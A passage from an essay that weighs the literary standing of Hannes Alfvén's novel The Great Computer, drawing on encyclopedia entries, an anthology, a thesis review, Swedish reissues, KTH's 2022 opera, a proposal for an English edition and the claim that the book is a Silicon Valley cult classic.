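In Sweden, Alfvén's name helped the book a good deal, though slowly. According to KTH, the reissue appeared under his own name in 1986, though Fredrikzon dates it to 1987. The 2022 opera would probably not exist without his Nobel Prize. Leif Handberg, who runs KTH's old reactor hall, told Andersson that people at KTH started discussing in spring 2019 how to mark fifty years since the award. As the anniversary approached, he heard about Blomdahl's unfinished opera, which Alfvén had described in an afterword to the book. KTH planned the new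 opera for December 2020, but the pandemic delayed it by two years.

An exhibition that autumn presented the book alongside Alfvén's plasma research and civic activism, according to the Nobel Prize Museum's *Space Waves and a Tale*. KTH's bicentenary project produced the exhibition with the opera as a partner, so it was part of the same celebration, not an independent judgement of the book. By then, Alfvén's Nobel Prize had begun to distort accounts of the book's history. KTH's *Opera in Reactor Hall a great success* (2023) says that the Nobel laureate wrote the book in 1970 and, in the next sentence, that it was published in 1966.

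### Reference books, an anthology and a thesis

A minor classic here means a book that specialists still cite and publishers still reprint, although few general readers know it. *The Great Computer* could fairly be called one in Sweden. The case is weak in English, because specialists have occasionally cited the book but no publisher has reprinted it.

The warmest judgement from a specialist source comes from Alfvén's entry in the SF Encyclopedia, signed with the initials of its long-time editors John Clute and Peter Nicholls. They write that the book argues "drily and wittily" that humanity is only an intermediate step in the evolution of machines, and they call this a "chilling perspective on our ultimate purpose". They also link the book to the Singularity, the idea that machines may one day advance beyond human understanding, because by the end computers run the world in terms that people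 cannot follow. They do not mention the wrist computers and home shopping that impress most later readers.

An entry of this kind is recognition, but it is weak evidence of rank, since the encyclopedia covers thousands of authors. The mention in SF Encyclopedia's *Computers* is stronger evidence, because a survey has to be selective about which books it includes. *Computers* traces the idea that machine intelligence is the end product of evolution, starting with John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932) and ending with Alfvén's book. That makes the book a landmark for one idea, though the survey gives it only half a sentence.

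The same encyclopedia also supplies some of the best evidence against the book's status as a minor classic. Its article on Sweden, by the critic John-Henri Holmberg, lists twelve books of fiction about oppressive or bureaucratic states. The list is limited to books by "centrally placed Swedish authors" or ones that have "achieved classic status" on their own. It includes P. C. Jersild's *Grisjakten* (1968), a satire in which an official sets about exterminating every pig in Sweden without asking why, but omits Alfvén's book, although his name appears among the cross-references at the end of the article.

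Holmberg may have left the book out because it does not fit the list very well. The listed books are mostly about a state that crushes individuals, whereas Alfvén's citizens are comfortable and the state has more or less dissolved. But Holmberg also writes at length in the article about other kinds of science fiction, including *Aniara*, and does not mention Alfvén there either.

The book is also missing from *Computers in Fiction* (Franklin, 2000), a survey that the American literary scholar H. Bruce Franklin wrote for the *Encyclopedia of Computer Science*. Readers of that encyclopedia might have been especially interested in a physicist's satire of computing. Franklin covers the 1960s in some detail and includes works written in other languages, among them several by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem and a Soviet novel, *World Soul*, about a supercomputer that scrambles people's identities.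 A short survey has to omit a great deal, but Franklin clearly did not exclude books for being foreign.

One anthologist, Abbe Mowshowitz, included an excerpt from the book in *Inside Information: Computers in Fiction* in 1977. Author Wars' *The Tale of the Big Computer (excerpt)* lists the anthology as an Addison-Wesley trade paperback of about 370 pages. Addison-Wesley was a leading publisher of computing textbooks, so the excerpt probably reached students and teachers who would not have picked up the Award paperback. It is the closest thing to an English reprint since 1969. Mowshowitz also gave the Computer History Museum its copy of the Award paperback, so the anthology and the museum's copy are evidence of only one person's admiration.

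Swedish literary scholars know the book but do not necessarily study it. Jakob Lien's thesis *Maskintankar* ("Machine Thoughts", 2024) examines how Swedish fiction and poetry of 1965 to 1980 connected people with digital technology. Mehrstam (2024), in a review titled *Jakob Lien, Maskintankar*, admired the thesis but noted that it had passed over "givna val" (obvious choices) such as Alfvén's book. The book would have suited the thesis, because its great breakdown deals with the same subject as Lien's last chapter of analysis, which is how computers turned from visible machines into infrastructure that people depend on without noticing.

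Lien's 413-page thesis covers the Agaton Sax children's detective stories and a novel about a water engineer that Mehrstam calls very obscure, but Lien evidently did not think a thesis on this subject had to include Alfvén. Mehrstam, who reviewed the thesis, does not say why Lien left the book out, and Lien may have had more to say about other works. That Mehrstam noticed its absence is still better evidence of the book's standing than a publisher's praise, because Mehrstam had nothing to sell.

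The most thorough treatment in America came from the art world. Triple Canopy published the essay by the Swedish artist Lundh in 2011, and Rhizome (2011), a New York organisation for digital art, carried an extract. Lundh admired the book, but the mystery of the lost opera drew her in.

### Swedish reissues and the opera at KTH

Swedish publishers have reissued the book three times since 1966. The 1969 paperback came out during its first success, but the editions of the 1980s and 2016, neither from Bonniers, show that some publishers still thought it worth printing decades later. According to the Manifund proposal, the 1980s edition appeared when people in the Nordic countries were again discussing AI, and the 2016 edition marked the book's fiftieth anniversary. Nobody gives sales figures for either, so they may have reached few readers.

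The opera reached a larger audience. *The Tale of the Great Computing Machine*, by the composer and singer Carl Unander-Scharin and the choreographer Åsa Unander-Scharin, ran for seventeen performances in December 2022 in the reactor hall, 25 metres underground. KTH reports that every performance sold out and that the four biggest Stockholm newspapers reviewed the opera well. Swedish Radio broadcast the whole work the following February. KTH was describing its own production and quotes none of the reviews, but it is very unlikely to have invented the sold-out run.

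It is unclear how much of this success belongs to the book, because the opera had a new libretto. Its human characters are named after chemical elements, mostly the gases of the atmosphere, and a computer system called Computa narrates. Near the end, two industrial robots play the instruments that people played at the beginning, which neatly stages Alfvén's idea that machines take over human tasks one after another. Andersson, who saw the opera for KTH's student magazine, called it a "dystopian story about the race between the human and the computer". She felt that doom was close and mentioned only a few lines that made people laugh. Alfvén's humans never race against the computers, and jokes about ministers and bureaucrats take up so much of his book that someone who knew only the opera might be surprised at how funny the original is.

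KTH also had its own reasons to stage the opera. Handberg said that if KTH was going to perform anything, "it had to be this", and a colleague in the communications department praised the opera's value for KTH's brand. The opera will return to the reactor hall on 17 September 2027, KTH's bicentenary year, according to KTH's *The Tale*. A second run suggests that the first was popular. But KTH, where Alfvén was a professor, is behind both runs, and no opera house without that connection has staged the work.

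### The case for a new English edition

The most ambitious claims for the book are in Fredrikzon's 2024 proposal on Manifund for a new English edition. The proposal is unsigned, but the degrees, post and 2024–2025 Stanford visit its author describes match those on KTH's page *Johan Fredrikzon*, which confirms that Fredrikzon wrote it.

Fredrikzon argues that the book is an early account of existential risk from superintelligence, the danger that machines far cleverer than people could end human civilisation or humanity itself. It is the first work he knows of in which this danger comes from a breakdown of government. As people hand over control, the connected systems become too complex for anyone to oversee. Eventually the machines have no need to exterminate people, who "are simply no longer needed for anything". He also finds in the book a slow version of the "intelligence explosion", the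 mathematician I. J. Good's idea that a clever enough machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. He thinks a short, funny novel could interest people who would never read a policy paper.

Fredrikzon is right that the book has no evil machine and that people give up control willingly, which sets it apart from *Colossus* and similar novels of the 1960s. His claim that it was among the first to imagine one machine intelligence running all of society is much weaker. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), as Franklin summarises it, a global machine makes every decision, people talk to each other through its screens, and civilisation ends when it breaks down. Franklin also mentions S. Fowler Wright's 1929 story "Automata", where machines come to do everything that people once did and finally wipe them out. Even the computer historian has a predecessor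 in Lem's *Memoirs Found in a Bathtub* (1961), where, on Franklin's reading, historian computers try to understand a vanished human civilisation. The phrase "singular machine intelligence" also fits the book poorly, because Alfvén describes a network of many computers.

Alfvén added a different sequence of events. Forster's survivors start again without the Machine, while Alfvén's rebuild the computers, blame people for the disaster, and shut themselves out of every important job. This is a good satirical idea, and it would be a better selling point for a new edition than being first.

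Fredrikzon wanted $20,000 for translation, promotion and his own work managing the project, and expected a publisher to spend another $30,000 to $40,000. On 7 November 2024 he added that Stanford University Press had "expressed interest" and that he now needed only funding. There is no sign that the press went ahead. Fredrikzon's KTH profile, updated after mid-October 2026, lists his forthcoming books with other publishers and even a side project on a polluted river, but does not mention an edition of Alfvén.

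He said a new edition was needed because the book was "largely forgotten", at least outside Scandinavia. In 2013 the blogger at Schlock Value bought the Award paperback for 90 cents, began it without knowing that a Nobel laureate had written it, and finished it "still not sure what I just read". The blogger disliked some of the jokes, including a calendar that runs from the first computer, with "B.C." for "Before Computer" and "A.D." for "After Data", but found the lack of characters a relief and wanted to see more books of the kind. The long review called the book "definitely interesting", though not necessarily good.

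### A cult classic in Silicon Valley?

KTH makes a much bigger claim, that the book has become "a cult classic in Silicon Valley". In the 2022 announcement the claim comes from Handberg, the opera's project manager, who had good reason to promote the book. KTH repeats it in a background note, where it also quotes a Wikipedia article that Handberg wrote, and in its 2023 report on the opera. All three statements may therefore come from Handberg, and KTH names no Silicon Valley readers in any of them.

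Both KTH articles also say that Alfvén split his time between Stockholm and the University of California at Berkeley, which is close to Silicon Valley. His California post was in fact in San Diego, several hundred miles to the south. The mistake may have made a local following sound more likely than it was.

The documented American admirers do not amount to a cult. Klüver loved the book, but he worked in New Jersey and, as Lundh notes, had written his thesis under Alfvén, so he was hardly a typical American reader. Mowshowitz's paperback ended up at the Computer History Museum in Silicon Valley, but as part of a donated collection.

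George Dyson, a historian of technology, is a better witness because he had no such tie to Alfvén. In *Turing's Cathedral*, his history of early computing, Dyson (2012) applied the book's vocabulary to Google, Facebook and Apple: "Teletotal was the personal computer; minitotal is the iPhone; neurototal will be next." He also named a chapter after the American edition. His history sold well among people interested in computers, and one commenter on the Schlock Value review had just learned of Alfvén's book from it. If the book has a following in Silicon Valley, Dyson may have done more to create it than the editions of the 1960s. But one historian and one commenter are too few to show a cult following, and neither is known to have worked in Silicon Valley.

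Fredrikzon's silence about the claim is the strongest reason to doubt it. He was a postdoctoral fellow at Berkeley from 2022 to 2024 and then went to Stanford, in Silicon Valley, where he designed a course on the history of existential risk from AI. If local engineers had been passing the book around, he was well placed to hear about it, and it would have been the obvious thing to tell an American publisher or donor. His Manifund proposal links to the KTH report that repeats the claim, but he did not mention the claim himself, and he told prospective funders that readers abroad had largely forgotten the book.
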